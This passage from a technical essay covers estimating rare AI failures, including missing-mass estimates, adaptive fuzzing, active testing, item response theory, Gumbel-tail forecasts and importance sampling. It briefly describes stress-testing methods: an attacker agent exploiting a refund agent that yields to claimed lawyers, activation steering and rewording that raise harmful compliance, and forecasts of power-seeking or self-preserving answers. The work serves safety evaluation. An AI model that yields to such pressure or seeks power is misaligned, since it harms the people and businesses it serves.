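The estimate also depends on what counts as a separate kind. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows this with data from wearable motion sensors. It defines blind-spot mass as the share of real use that falls into kinds with fewer than τ examples in the data, so τ = 1 gives the missing mass. Dividing 1,533 five-second recordings of two people by activity, such as walking, gave 14 kinds. Adding the tilt of the chest sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. The measured gap grew with each refinement, although the recordings stayed the same.

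With an even finer sorting of a different set of recordings, about 95% of use fell into kinds with fewer than five examples. Pal and colleagues found the same figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, and concluded that the problem is general. The match is weak evidence for that conclusion, because coarser categories would have lowered the figure in either dataset. Pal and colleagues also computed these results from each kind's share of the recorded data, which is zero for any kind that never occurred. The 95% therefore measures how sparse the existing data are, not the chance of seeing a new kind, which a Good-Turing estimate would measure.

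The developer of the refund agent could get almost any answer by changing the categories:

| How the developer sorts 3,000 conversations | Kinds seen once | Estimated missing mass |
|---|---|---|
| By ten broad topics | 0 | 0% |
| By topic, tone and what the agent did | 45 | 1.5% |
| By exact wording | 3,000 | 100% |

Finer sorting never lowers the estimate, because a kind seen twice may split into two kinds seen once, while a kind seen once can't split. All three answers are correct for their own definition of a kind. Testers could sensibly count two failures as the same kind if one repair would fix both, but they often can't apply this rule until they know the cause. At the very least, they should choose the categories before looking at the results and report them with the estimate.

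Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) had this problem with language models in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*. They asked each of nine models 30,000 times to name 20 mathematical theorems, checked the answers against reference works and estimated how many theorems each model could name. ChatGPT-4o named 702 items with "theorem" in the name, an estimated 59% of the total it could produce. When they also accepted lemmas, laws, formulas and similar results, the count rose to 974 and the estimated share fell to 40%.

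Some of the estimated totals are impossible. DeepSeek-V3 is estimated to know 241 theorems but only 203 items in the broader category that includes them. Mistral-7B is estimated to know 1,723 diseases of particular body parts but only 1,276 diseases of any kind. Li and colleagues extrapolated to 100 times as many queries as they had made, far beyond the range in which the sample alone supports a forecast. Their claim that models typically reveal 20–50% of what they know is therefore poorly supported, and their own figures for theorems and diseases range from 19% to 100%.

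### Why some assumption about rare kinds is necessary

With fixed categories and a truly random sample, the difference between the Good-Turing estimate and the missing mass shrinks toward zero as the sample grows, whatever the distribution. But a developer concerned about rare failures needs a small relative error, because an estimate of one in a million is badly wrong if the true value is one in 100,000. Mossel and Ohannessian proved that even under these conditions, no method can guarantee an arbitrarily small relative error for every distribution, however large the sample.

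Their proof starts with kinds whose probabilities halve each time: 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. It splits every kind after the first into two, one with a quarter of the probability and the other with three quarters, without revealing which is which. A sample might then contain every kind up to a certain pair, only one member of that pair, and nothing rarer. If that member is the less likely one, the missing mass is 40% larger than if it is the more likely one. The data look the same in both cases, so every method gives the same estimate for both and must be wrong in at least one. Samples like this keep occurring with at least some fixed probability at larger and larger sample sizes.

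The proof shows only that errors above 0.01% of the true value keep occurring with a probability above 0.01%, so it does not rule out good rough estimates. The Good-Turing estimate also has a small relative error when rare kinds follow a power law, because there are then always many kinds only slightly rarer than those already seen. The power-law assumption seems reasonable for the topics people raise with a chatbot. It is harder to defend for catastrophic failures, which might consist of a few isolated kinds, with no others of similar rarity from which to infer them.

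Sample size sets a more practical limit. With 3,000 tests, the smallest estimate above zero is one in 3,000, so the method can't distinguish a missing mass of one in 100,000 from one in ten million.

### Why adaptive testing breaks the estimate

The derivation assumes that every test is an independent draw from the same distribution, but adaptive testing violates this assumption by design. *Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing* (Liyanage, 2021) explains how this happens in greybox fuzzing, the adaptive kind of fuzzing that AFL performs. When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer adds it to the seeds and uses it to make later inputs. Each new seed changes the distribution, and the probability of hitting a particular bug rises over time.

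Something similar would happen with an AI agent that attacks the refund agent. Suppose its first 2,700 tests reveal 15 kinds of behaviour that occur only once. The attacker then discovers that the refund agent gives in to customers who claim to be lawyers, and its last 300 tests, all based on this trick, reveal another 30. The formula gives a 45/3,000, or 1.5%, chance that the next test will reveal a new kind of behaviour. But that test will also use the trick, so the chance is closer to 30/300, or 10%.

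In 2018, Böhme ran AFL on six programs for a total of 8.2 months and found that the estimates worked reasonably well. In the JPEG example, however, a forecast made after ten minutes was that code coverage would be 71.7% five minutes later. It was actually 83.3%, because the fuzzer had found a way into new parts of the program. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) later found that the standard estimators systematically and substantially understate the risk. An engineer who stops testing when the estimated risk is acceptable might have needed to run the fuzzer for orders of magnitude longer.

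Böhme and colleagues proposed two corrections. The reset estimator restarts its count during the campaign so that old results don't dilute new ones. The mean-local estimator makes a separate Good-Turing estimate for the inputs derived from each seed, then averages these estimates, weighted by how often the fuzzer picks each seed. Liyanage reports that the Good-Turing version of the mean-local estimator was almost never too low.

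Lee and Böhme later tested both estimators on eight programs, with 20 runs of 24 hours for each program. The reset estimator was too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program, and by about 2,600 on average. The mean-local estimator was too high by a factor of about 70, partly because seeds that the fuzzer has not yet used start with very high estimates. Counting tests instead of pieces of code reduced that factor to about 33. With average errors, if the true chance of a discovery were 1%, the reset estimator would put it at 0.0004% and the original mean-local estimator at 70%. The mean-local estimator is safer, but a developer who waited for it to fall below a strict threshold could keep testing long after it made sense to stop.

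Even a perfect correction would estimate only the chance that the tester's next case reveals something new, and an attacking agent's cases are very different from an ordinary customer's. A simpler solution is to separate searching from measuring. The developer can run an adaptive search for as long as it is useful, freeze the list of kinds of behaviour it has found, and then draw a fresh random sample of real conversations. If 12 of 3,000 conversations show a kind that isn't on the list, the list misses about 0.4% of real use, with an ordinary margin of error. If none do, the upper limit is about 0.1%, by the rule of three. The adaptive search doesn't bias this estimate, because it doesn't affect which conversations are sampled.

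## Choosing each test from the results so far

Adaptive testing invalidates the Good-Turing estimate, but for some problems it needs far fewer tests than any fixed suite. How many fewer tests it needs depends on how much each result reveals about untested cases.

### When earlier results help

Suppose the refund agent pays every request up to a hidden limit between 0 and 1,000 and refuses everything above it. A developer who must send every request in one batch needs about 1,000 of them to find the limit to within 1. An adaptive tester asks for 500 first, then for 750 if the agent pays or 250 if it refuses. Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten requests are enough (2^10 = 1,024). The search works only because the agent switches from paying to refusing once. If the agent also paid requests for exactly 777, above its limit, the search would almost certainly miss that exception.

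Suppose there are 1,000 unrelated scenarios and the agent fails in one of them. Finding that failure by trying the scenarios in random order takes 500.5 tests on average, and adaptive choice can't improve on that. Every result before the failure is a pass, so a tester who follows a definite rule will try the scenarios in an order they could have written down in advance.

A theorem from information-based complexity, the mathematics of solving problems from a limited number of measurements, extends this argument. Let f(x) be the severity of the failure at input x, and suppose that:

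- the tester wants a quantity S(f) that depends linearly on f, such as its average;
- each measurement is also linear in f, such as its value at one input;
- the set of functions that f could be is convex (any weighted average of two members is a member) and symmetric (if f is a member, so is −f);
- the method uses no randomness, and its error is the largest it makes on any function in the set.

The best fixed list of n measurements then has at most twice the error of the best adaptive method with n measurements. Heinrich (2024), in *Randomized Complexity of Mean Computation and the Adaption Problem*, credits this result to two 1980 works, one by Gal and Micchelli and one by Traub and Woźniakowski. *Randomized versus deterministic optimization for convex and symmetric input classes* (2026) traces a related result to Smolyak and Bakhvalov: once the measurements are fixed, a weighted sum of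 the measured values is as good as any other way of combining them.

The proof is short. Run the adaptive method on the function that is zero everywhere, and use the measurements it makes as the fixed list. Suppose two functions f and g in the set give the same results on this list. By convexity and symmetry, h = (f − g)/2 and −h are also in the set, and every measurement of either is zero. The adaptive method can't tell h from −h, so it gives the same answer for both and has an error of at least |S(h)| on one of them. The fixed method can answer with the value of S for any function that matches its results, so its error is at most

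|S(f) − S(g)| = 2|S(h)|.

Subtracting 0.5 from severities between 0 and 1 makes their range symmetric about zero, so the theorem covers the smooth severity functions used in the covering-radius bound. That bound concerns the largest severity, which isn't linear, but the argument about passes still applies. If every test scores zero, the adaptive tester runs the same tests as a list that could have been written in advance. With 100 features, 3,000 adaptive tests can therefore leave gaps as large as those left by 3,000 fixed tests.

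The theorem doesn't apply to the hidden limit because the set of possible functions in that example isn't convex. Averaging an agent with a limit of 200 and one with a limit of 600 gives an agent that pays half of the requests in between, and no single limit describes it. Novak's survey *On the power of adaption* (1996) concluded that the value of adaptive choice depends heavily on what we know about the problem beforehand, and that small changes in the assumptions can reverse the answer. For example, *The Cost of Deterministic, Adaptive, Automatic Algorithms* (2013) replaces balls of functions with cones, for which adaptive choice may help.

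Adaptive methods can also gain more when the set is not symmetric. *On the power of adaption and randomization 2* (Krieg, Novak and Ullrich, 2026) proves that for any convex set, a fixed list of 2n − 1 measurements has at most 27n times the error of the best adaptive method with n measurements. The gain may be much smaller than this on most problems.

Randomness changes the answer even for convex, symmetric sets. Novak asked in 1996 whether the gain from adaptive choice stays below some constant factor when methods may choose measurements at random, and Heinrich showed that it doesn't. In one of his examples, the task is to estimate the average of a large table of numbers. The adaptive method takes a small random sample from each row to estimate how large its entries are, then uses these estimates to decide how many entries to sample from each row. For some sets of tables, its error with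 n measurements is smaller than that of any non-adaptive random method by a factor of about n^(1/4), ignoring constants and logarithms. For 10,000 measurements, n^(1/4) is 10.

### Neyman allocation

Statisticians have long used a similar idea in surveys. Divide the cases into groups, where group h makes up a share W_h of all cases and its scores have a standard deviation of σ_h. If the tester draws n_h random cases from each group and weights the group averages by their shares, the variance of the estimate is

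sum of W_h^2 × σ_h^2 / n_h.

One more test in group h lowers this sum by about W_h^2 × σ_h^2 / n_h^2. At the best split, the reduction is the same for every group, since otherwise moving a test from one group to another would help. So n_h must be proportional to W_h × σ_h. This rule is Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, and with n tests in total it gives a variance of

(sum of W_h × σ_h)^2 / n.

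Suppose 90% of conversations are easy and the agent fails 1% of them, while 10% are hard and it fails half. The overall failure rate is 5.9%, so the variance for a simple random sample is 0.059 × 0.941 / n, or 0.0555/n. The standard deviations are sqrt(0.01 × 0.99) = 0.0995 for easy cases and 0.5 for hard ones, so Neyman allocation gives

(0.9 × 0.0995 + 0.1 × 0.5)^2 / n = 0.0195/n.

That is about 2.85 times smaller. To match the precision of 3,000 random tests, the developer needs about 1,053 tests, 676 easy and 377 hard. If the developer instead sampled each group in proportion to its size, they would need about 1,830.

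The saving depends on how well the groups separate failures from passes. If the agent failed 5% of the easy cases and 14% of the hard ones, the overall rate would still be 5.9%, but Neyman allocation would save only 4% of the tests.

When failures are rare, targeted testing could require far fewer tests, but it is hard to justify. Suppose the agent fails once in 100,000 conversations, and all the failures lie in a known 0.1% of them. Testing only that 0.1% gives the same precision with about a thousandth of the tests, but the developer has to know that the other 99.9% contains no failures. By the rule of three, even showing that the failure rate in that 99.9% is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tests without a failure.

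### Active testing

A developer seldom knows beforehand which cases are hard. Active testing uses a second model, the surrogate, to predict this. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, describe a version with these steps:

1. The tester collects a pool of N inputs whose correct answers are unknown.
2. The surrogate estimates how likely each possible answer is to be correct.
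3. From these estimates, the tester computes the loss (a penalty for wrong answers) to expect from the tested model on each input, and draws an input with a probability proportional to it.
4. Someone supplies the correct answer, or label, and the tester records the actual loss.
5. After M draws, the tester takes a weighted average of the losses.

The weights are necessary because the sample contains too many difficult inputs. If the tester draws input i with probability q_i and may draw it again, the right weight is 1/(N × q_i). The expected weighted loss is then

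sum of q_i × loss_i / (N × q_i) = (1/N) × sum of loss_i,

which is the average over the whole pool. A failure on an input with five times the average chance of selection counts for a fifth of a failure. Active testing doesn't draw the same input twice, so it uses a slightly more complicated weight, known as LURE. For the m-th draw, the weight is

1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1),

where q is the probability with which the tester chose that input. If every remaining input was equally likely, the weight is exactly 1. The estimate is unbiased however poor the surrogate is, although a poor surrogate can make it less precise than random sampling.

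Earlier versions retrained the surrogate after each label, which takes a lot of computation with large models. Berrada and colleagues instead put a few labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt and then left it unchanged. They tested versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 3 on text classification, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews, and on multiple-choice questions. With up to 400 labels, their method reduced the squared error on the four text-classification tasks by a median of 32% compared with random sampling. Random sampling would need about 47% more labels to achieve the same reduction. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters also worked for testing a model ten times its size.

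Active testing did worse than random sampling in one case, when the largest surrogate guided the testing of an equally large model on film reviews. Berrada and colleagues looked at the 45 reviews with the highest losses and found that 75% had wrong labels. A tester who looks for surprising failures will also find the judge's mistakes. Removing the 136 reviews with the highest losses solved the problem.

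Some methods use the surrogate to predict the losses for unlabelled inputs. In Berrada and colleagues' experiments, this was usually less accurate because the surrogate's errors directly affected the estimate. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) combines easily computed predictions for the whole pool with a correction from the labelled inputs.

Active testing works less well on models that write out their answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, adapted the LURE method to such answers in two ways, and neither beat random sampling on any of four benchmarks. They attribute this to the weights, because a question that the surrogate is confident about but the tested model gets wrong is unlikely to be selected and has a huge weight if it is. One such failure can dominate the estimate.

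Their alternative is to have the surrogate answer every question ten times, sort the questions into five groups by how much the answers differ in meaning, and sample at random within each group. The number of labels for a group is proportional to its size times

sqrt(p × (1 − p)) + 0.75,

where p is the average share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one. Liu and colleagues then compared how many labels the two approaches needed for the same squared error:

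| Benchmark | Surrogate and tested model | Labels with random sampling | Labels with groups | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (academic knowledge) | Qwen-3.5 4B, 9B | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | Qwen-3.5 2B, 4B | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | GPT-5.4 Nano, GPT-5.4 | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench (questions about images) | Qwen-3-VL 2B, 4B | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

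The average saving is 22.9%, far less than the 65% in the refund example. The saving is limited by how well the surrogate's uncertainty predicts the tested model's mistakes. A better allocation formula would add little. On MMLU-Redux, the squared error averaged 83.7% of that for random sampling, compared with 82.8% for true Neyman allocation over the same groups. The constant 0.75 keeps the allocation cautious by preventing any group from having more than 1.67 times the sampling rate of another. In the refund example, the ratio is 5.

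Neither study is adaptive in the strict sense, since the surrogates don't change as labels arrive. Their savings come from a prediction made before the test. Both studies used questions with definite correct answers, so they offer little guidance on long conversations with a refund agent.

### How to judge an estimator

Researchers usually compare such methods by root mean squared error (RMSE), the typical distance between an estimate and the true score. Zhu, Wu and Xu (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators*, argue that RMSE can hide a systematic error. They ran an active-testing method and random sampling 100 times each on ten datasets, with up to 100 labels. On a set of newsgroup posts, where the model's true accuracy was 69.5%, the RMSE of active testing stayed at about 3.5 percentage points from 10 labels to 100 because the spread between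 runs shrank as the bias grew. Beyond 60 labels, the active-testing estimates were consistently too high.

The common alternative is a significance test of whether the average estimate differs from the truth. This has the opposite weakness, because it rejects a very consistent method for a trivial bias and accepts an erratic one. The two criteria favoured different methods in 22 of 30 comparisons. Zhu and colleagues therefore propose testing whether the average estimate lies within a chosen tolerance of the truth. A method passes if

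|bias| + t × s/sqrt(N) < tolerance,

where s is the spread of the estimates over N runs and t is a constant from statistical tables.

However, their automatic procedure sets the tolerance to a fixed margin plus t × s/sqrt(N). The spread then cancels from both sides, so the test only checks whether the bias is below the margin. On physics questions, with a margin of 0.78 percentage points, active testing had failed by the time 35 labels had been collected, while random sampling passed. But at 60 labels, the RMSE was 4.9 points for active testing and 6.1 for random sampling. A developer normally runs the method once, so the lower RMSE would have made active testing the better choice there. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, active testing had both a higher RMSE and a larger bias than random sampling.

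RMSE is still the best single measure for someone who needs one estimate, but researchers should report bias too, since more labels won't necessarily remove it. The biased method in this study groups the inputs and starts from prior beliefs about accuracy. It doesn't use the LURE weights, so its bias isn't evidence against them.

### Adaptive exams for models

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, makes a benchmark more like the search for the hidden limit by arranging questions and models on a common scale. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025), the probability that a model with ability θ answers a question correctly is

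P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply success rises with ability. The researchers first estimate the models' abilities and the question parameters together, choosing the values that best fit a table of which models got which questions right. For a new model, they keep the question parameters fixed and estimate only its ability, θ.

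The information that a question provides about θ is

a^2 × P × (1 − P),

which is largest when the model has an even chance of success. The adaptive test asks the most informative question, updates θ and repeats. The standard error of θ is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. If a = 1, each question with a 50% chance of success provides 0.25 units of information, and 100 of them bring the standard error down to 0.2. Questions that the model gets right 95% of the time provide 0.0475 units each, so the same precision takes 526 of them.

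Hofmann and colleagues fitted the questions in six benchmarks to results from 102 models. They then tested six other models at 61 to 94 points each during training. To check validity, they predicted each model's rank on one benchmark from another that measures a similar ability, and recorded how many places off the prediction was. They also measured how much scores jumped between successive points.

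| Questions per benchmark | Method | Average rank error | Fluctuation during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Random questions, plain accuracy | 20.0 | 29.0 |
| 10 | Random questions, fitted ability | 14.1 | 18.2 |
| 10 | Adaptive questions, fitted ability | 10.1 | 10.7 |
| 500 | Random questions, plain accuracy | 9.1 | 10.2 |
| 500 | Random questions, fitted ability | 8.4 | 10.9 |
| 500 | Adaptive questions, fitted ability | 8.3 | 4.9 |

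With ten questions, adaptive choice clearly reduces both rank error and fluctuation. With 500, it hardly changes the rank error but still halves the fluctuation. On MMLU, the adaptive test had better validity and less fluctuation than random sampling with fifty times as many questions.

The adaptive test also avoided mislabelled questions, selecting about one across 100 tests of 100 questions each, compared with 75 for random selection. In a table of past results, a mislabelled question tends to have low discrimination, since able models do no better on it than weak ones, so the adaptive test passes over it. Active testing tended to select mislabelled questions because it favours questions on which a model seems to fail unexpectedly.

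The fitted scale is less useful for models stronger than those used to build it. Questions that none of the 102 models could answer all have the same maximum difficulty, so the test can't tell which of them are harder. A much better model would soon receive only these questions. Hofmann and colleagues recommend refitting the scale regularly. In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a review of 119 papers, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that savings may shrink when new models differ greatly from old ones, and that random sampling can remain competitive. They found no proportion of questions that is safe to remove from every benchmark.

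A model's raw score on an adaptive test is also nearly meaningless, because strong and weak models both receive questions they get right about half the time. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), which applies the method to an AI agent in commercial use, notes that the selected questions are informative but not representative. To estimate the full score, the tester has to use θ to predict the result on every question the model didn't receive.

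Researchers have begun to use adaptive tests for safety. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies Hofmann and colleagues' procedure to safety benchmarks, and *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive selections from a suite of 5,255 questions. The second paper points out that difficulty can't be estimated for a question that every model passes, because the best-fitting value is minus infinity. Such a question provides almost no information about θ, so an adaptive test is unlikely to select it. But if passing means refusing to help with a bioweapon, the developer needs to know about the first model that fails. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) cites savings of up to 90% from adaptive selection, but cautions that new or safety-critical tests may lack the past results the method depends on.

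### The pool sets the limit

All these methods estimate a score on a pool of cases already collected. Suppose the hard cases for the refund agent are legal threats, which make up 10% of real conversations but only 2% of the pool. If the agent fails on 50% of legal threats and 1% of other cases, its true failure rate is 5.9%, but its failure rate on the pool is about 2.0%. A perfect surrogate would help the developer reach the 2.0% with fewer labels and a narrow margin of error, which could make the wrong figure look more trustworthy.

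If the developer learns the real share of legal threats, they can correct the estimate by weighting the two groups to match. But weighting can't correct for a kind of conversation that has no examples in the pool. To find such conversations, the developer needs a search that creates new cases instead of choosing among existing ones.

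## Forecasting rare failures from small samples

A developer can learn something about failures that are missing from a sample by measuring how close the model came to failing. Suppose the refund agent turns down an improper refund in two tests, but would pay it once in a hundred repeats of the first test and once in a billion repeats of the second. Both tests count as passes, but the first is a near-failure. Jones and colleagues forecast rare failures by extrapolating from the tests in a sample where the model came closest to failing.

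### Elicitation probability

The elicitation probability p is the chance that a model shows a given behaviour in one answer to a fixed input. It is often small but not zero. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tested five models on 313 openly harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of them when it always chose its most likely next token. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Some of these answers may have been misjudged as harmful, since a judge that wrongly flags one refusal in 10,000 would flag about 63% of the requests at least once. But the same judge flagged far fewer requests for Olmo, so its mistakes probably don't explain most of those it flagged for Llama.

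Testers can estimate p by sampling many answers. If the behaviour is one exact sentence, they can calculate p much faster by multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to each token in the sentence. Jones and colleagues mostly did this, then converted p to a score, using natural logarithms:

score = −log(−log p).

The score is −2.63 when p is one in a million, −2.22 when p is one in 10,000 and 0.37 when p is 50%. It can take any value, so a straight-line forecast of the score always converts to a probability between 0 and 1.

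### The Gumbel-tail fit

The forecast for a deployment of n queries has five steps:

1. The tester draws m queries from the distribution expected in deployment, finds p for each, and keeps the ten highest scores.
2. For each of these, the tester estimates S, the share of all possible queries with a higher score. For the i-th highest score, the estimate is i/(m + 1).
3. The tester fits a straight line, log S = a × score + b, by least squares. The slope a is negative because fewer queries exceed a higher score.
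4. The riskiest of n queries should have about the score that one query in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives a score of −(log n + b)/a.
5. The tester converts the score back to a probability, p = exp(−exp(−score)).

Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a p of one in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a p of one in 10,000. The tenfold increase in queries raises the highest score by 0.405, from −2.626 to −2.220. A deployment of 100,000 queries is two more tenfold increases, so the line predicts a highest score of −2.220 + 0.811 = −1.409, or a p of about 1.7%. The riskiest query in testing fails once in 10,000 attempts, but the tester should expect the riskiest query in deployment to fail about once in 60.

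The same calculation is easier with powers of ten. The exponent goes from −6 to −4, so each step multiplies it by two thirds. The next two exponents are −2.67 and −1.78, and 10^−1.78 is 1.7%.

This forecast is very sensitive to the highest scores. If the riskiest of the 1,000 queries had a p of 10^−3.5 instead of 10^−4, the forecast would be 6.4%, and with a p of 10^−4.5 it would be 0.3%. Using ten scores instead of two reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

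Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum of many draws approaches one of three types. For the Gumbel type, log S is almost linear at high scores. Jones and colleagues expect this type by analogy with training, where a model's error falls predictably as computation grows. Drawing more queries and keeping the riskiest is a little like optimising for risk. The analogy is loose, so the method should be judged on how well it forecasts.

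### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information. They measured how likely four Claude models were to produce a particular harmful sentence in reply. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries as tests and separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000 to simulate deployment. For comparison, they tried a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary queries largely determine its forecast of the extremes.

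| | Gumbel-tail fit | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Average error for the riskiest query, in orders of magnitude | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts for the riskiest query that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error for the share of queries above a risk threshold, in orders of magnitude | 0.8 | 3.7 |

The Gumbel-tail forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude covers the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000. Larger test sets reduced the average error from 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

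Many low-risk queries can together make a failure likely, so the riskiest query isn't always the main concern. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk from 1,000 test queries, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

In another experiment, the queries instructed a model to act as an assistant for some job, such as sales or medicine. The behaviour was choosing a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. When no test query had a p above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the errors were 14 and 18 points respectively.

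These results are encouraging for a method that needs only a few hundred queries, but the conditions were favourable. The test and deployment queries came from the same source, and the deployments were at most 900 times as large as the tests. ChatGPT receives 2.5 billion messages a day, which is 2.5 million times the size of a 1,000-query test. Most of the experiments also counted harmful answers only if they had a specific wording. A smaller check sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale word. In that check, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest p would exceed 50% in 75% of cases.

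### Forecasts that are too low

The method fails if the line bends beyond the range of the test scores, or if the tests lack the kinds of query that turn out worst in deployment. Suppose one customer in 5,000 claims to be a lawyer, and the refund agent gives in to half of them. A sample of 1,000 conversations has an 82% chance of containing no such customer, and the line would then be fitted only to other customers. A deployment of 100,000 conversations would include about 20 customers who claim to be lawyers, and the agent would give in to about 10 of them. The developer might learn from a Good-Turing estimate that some kinds of conversation are missing, but not how risky they are.

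In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) proved that random noise tends to make forecasts from ten scores too high, while a kind of query missing from the test set makes them too low. They also took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60, even though the deployment set was only about eight times as large as the test set.

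An offensive first word is a narrow behaviour, and all the prompts came from one collection. This is still the most serious evidence against the method so far, because developers who rely on forecasts that are too low will release models they should have held back. For each topic, one model following one set of instructions wrote all of Jones and colleagues' queries, so they were probably more alike than real prompts, and a small test set was less likely to miss an important kind of query.

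Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its risks become easier to forecast. In a test on a model that had to keep a password secret, their training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, while training the model simply to leak less reduced it by a factor of less than 6. In a version without safeguards, rewarding predictability improved the forecast but raised the highest probability of a leak from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore blocks changes that would directly raise a risk score. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, which reduces the typical error by less than half.

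### Importance sampling

Extrapolation tries to predict failures without producing any. Importance sampling deliberately makes them common in testing and then corrects for this with weights, as active testing does. If input x occurs with probability P(x) in real use and Q(x) in testing, then

failure rate = average over tests drawn from Q of [P(x)/Q(x) × result(x)],

where the result is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. This average is correct for any Q that gives every possible failure some chance of being drawn.

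Suppose legal threats make up 0.1% of real conversations. The refund agent fails on 1% of them and never fails otherwise, so its failure rate is one in 100,000. A random sample of 3,000 conversations would contain 0.03 failures on average. If the developer makes half of the 3,000 tests legal threats, about 15 will fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 15 × 0.002/3,000, or one in 100,000. The developer would need about 1.5 million random conversations to see 15 failures.

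The estimate can be badly wrong if the developer has overlooked another source of failures. Suppose the agent also fails in one of every 50,000 ordinary conversations, which makes the true failure rate three in 100,000. There is a 97% chance that none of the 1,500 ordinary tests will contain such a failure, in which case the estimate will still be about one in 100,000, a third of the true rate. If one of these failures appears, its weight of about 2 pushes the estimate to nearly 70 in 100,000.

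*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies importance sampling to a model's answers to a fixed query. The researchers make the model less safe by adding a vector to its internal activations, then sample answers from this altered version. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. With 500 samples, they could estimate a harmful-answer probability of about one in 10,000, and they generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. This method could replace the fixed sentences in Jones and colleagues' forecasts, but it requires access to the model's weights. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) addresses the same fixed-input problem.

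A precise estimate of p for one query may be a poor guide to p for similar queries. The researchers had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the target. For one request to the model Phi-4, rewording raised the estimated p from about one in a million to 19%. Developers should therefore usually use part of their budget to test more wordings instead of measuring each one more precisely.

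They also used estimates from 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the remaining 70%, and found the predictions reliable. However, they split the rewordings at random, so versions of nearly every request must have appeared in both parts. The unseen part was also only 2.3 times as large as the measured part. Both facts make this test much easier than forecasting a real deployment.

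### Estimating a probability without finding an example

Importance sampling gives an estimate of zero if the search finds no failure. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares it with methods that need no example of a failure. Each method had 65,536 runs to estimate how often random inputs from a known distribution make a small language model choose a particular next token. The true probabilities, which Wu and Hilton found by running about 4.3 billion inputs, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

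Two of the methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that favour the target token. Another recorded the model's internal state just before the output, split each state into two parts, and combined every first part with every second part. From 65,536 states, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the token. This assumes that the two parts vary independently.

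Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by recombination. A simple bell-curve method was barely better than guessing the same probability every time. But before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) introduced a score that can handle estimates of zero without this adjustment, and a new method that moves through the model's internal states in stages towards the rare output. This method often did best when overestimates and underestimates were penalised equally. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate.

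Wu and Hilton think such methods are still worth studying because an output's probability can be easy to estimate even when searching for an input that produces it is hopeless. A cryptographic hash function, for example, turns any text into a scrambled code of fixed length. Nobody can feasibly find a text that produces a chosen code, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate of that code's probability. A language model might likewise have dangerous inputs that no search can find. So far, though, the evidence comes from models with up to four layers and outputs of a single token. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows that calculation can be more efficient than random sampling, but the networks it studies are simple and untrained.

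### Simulated driving

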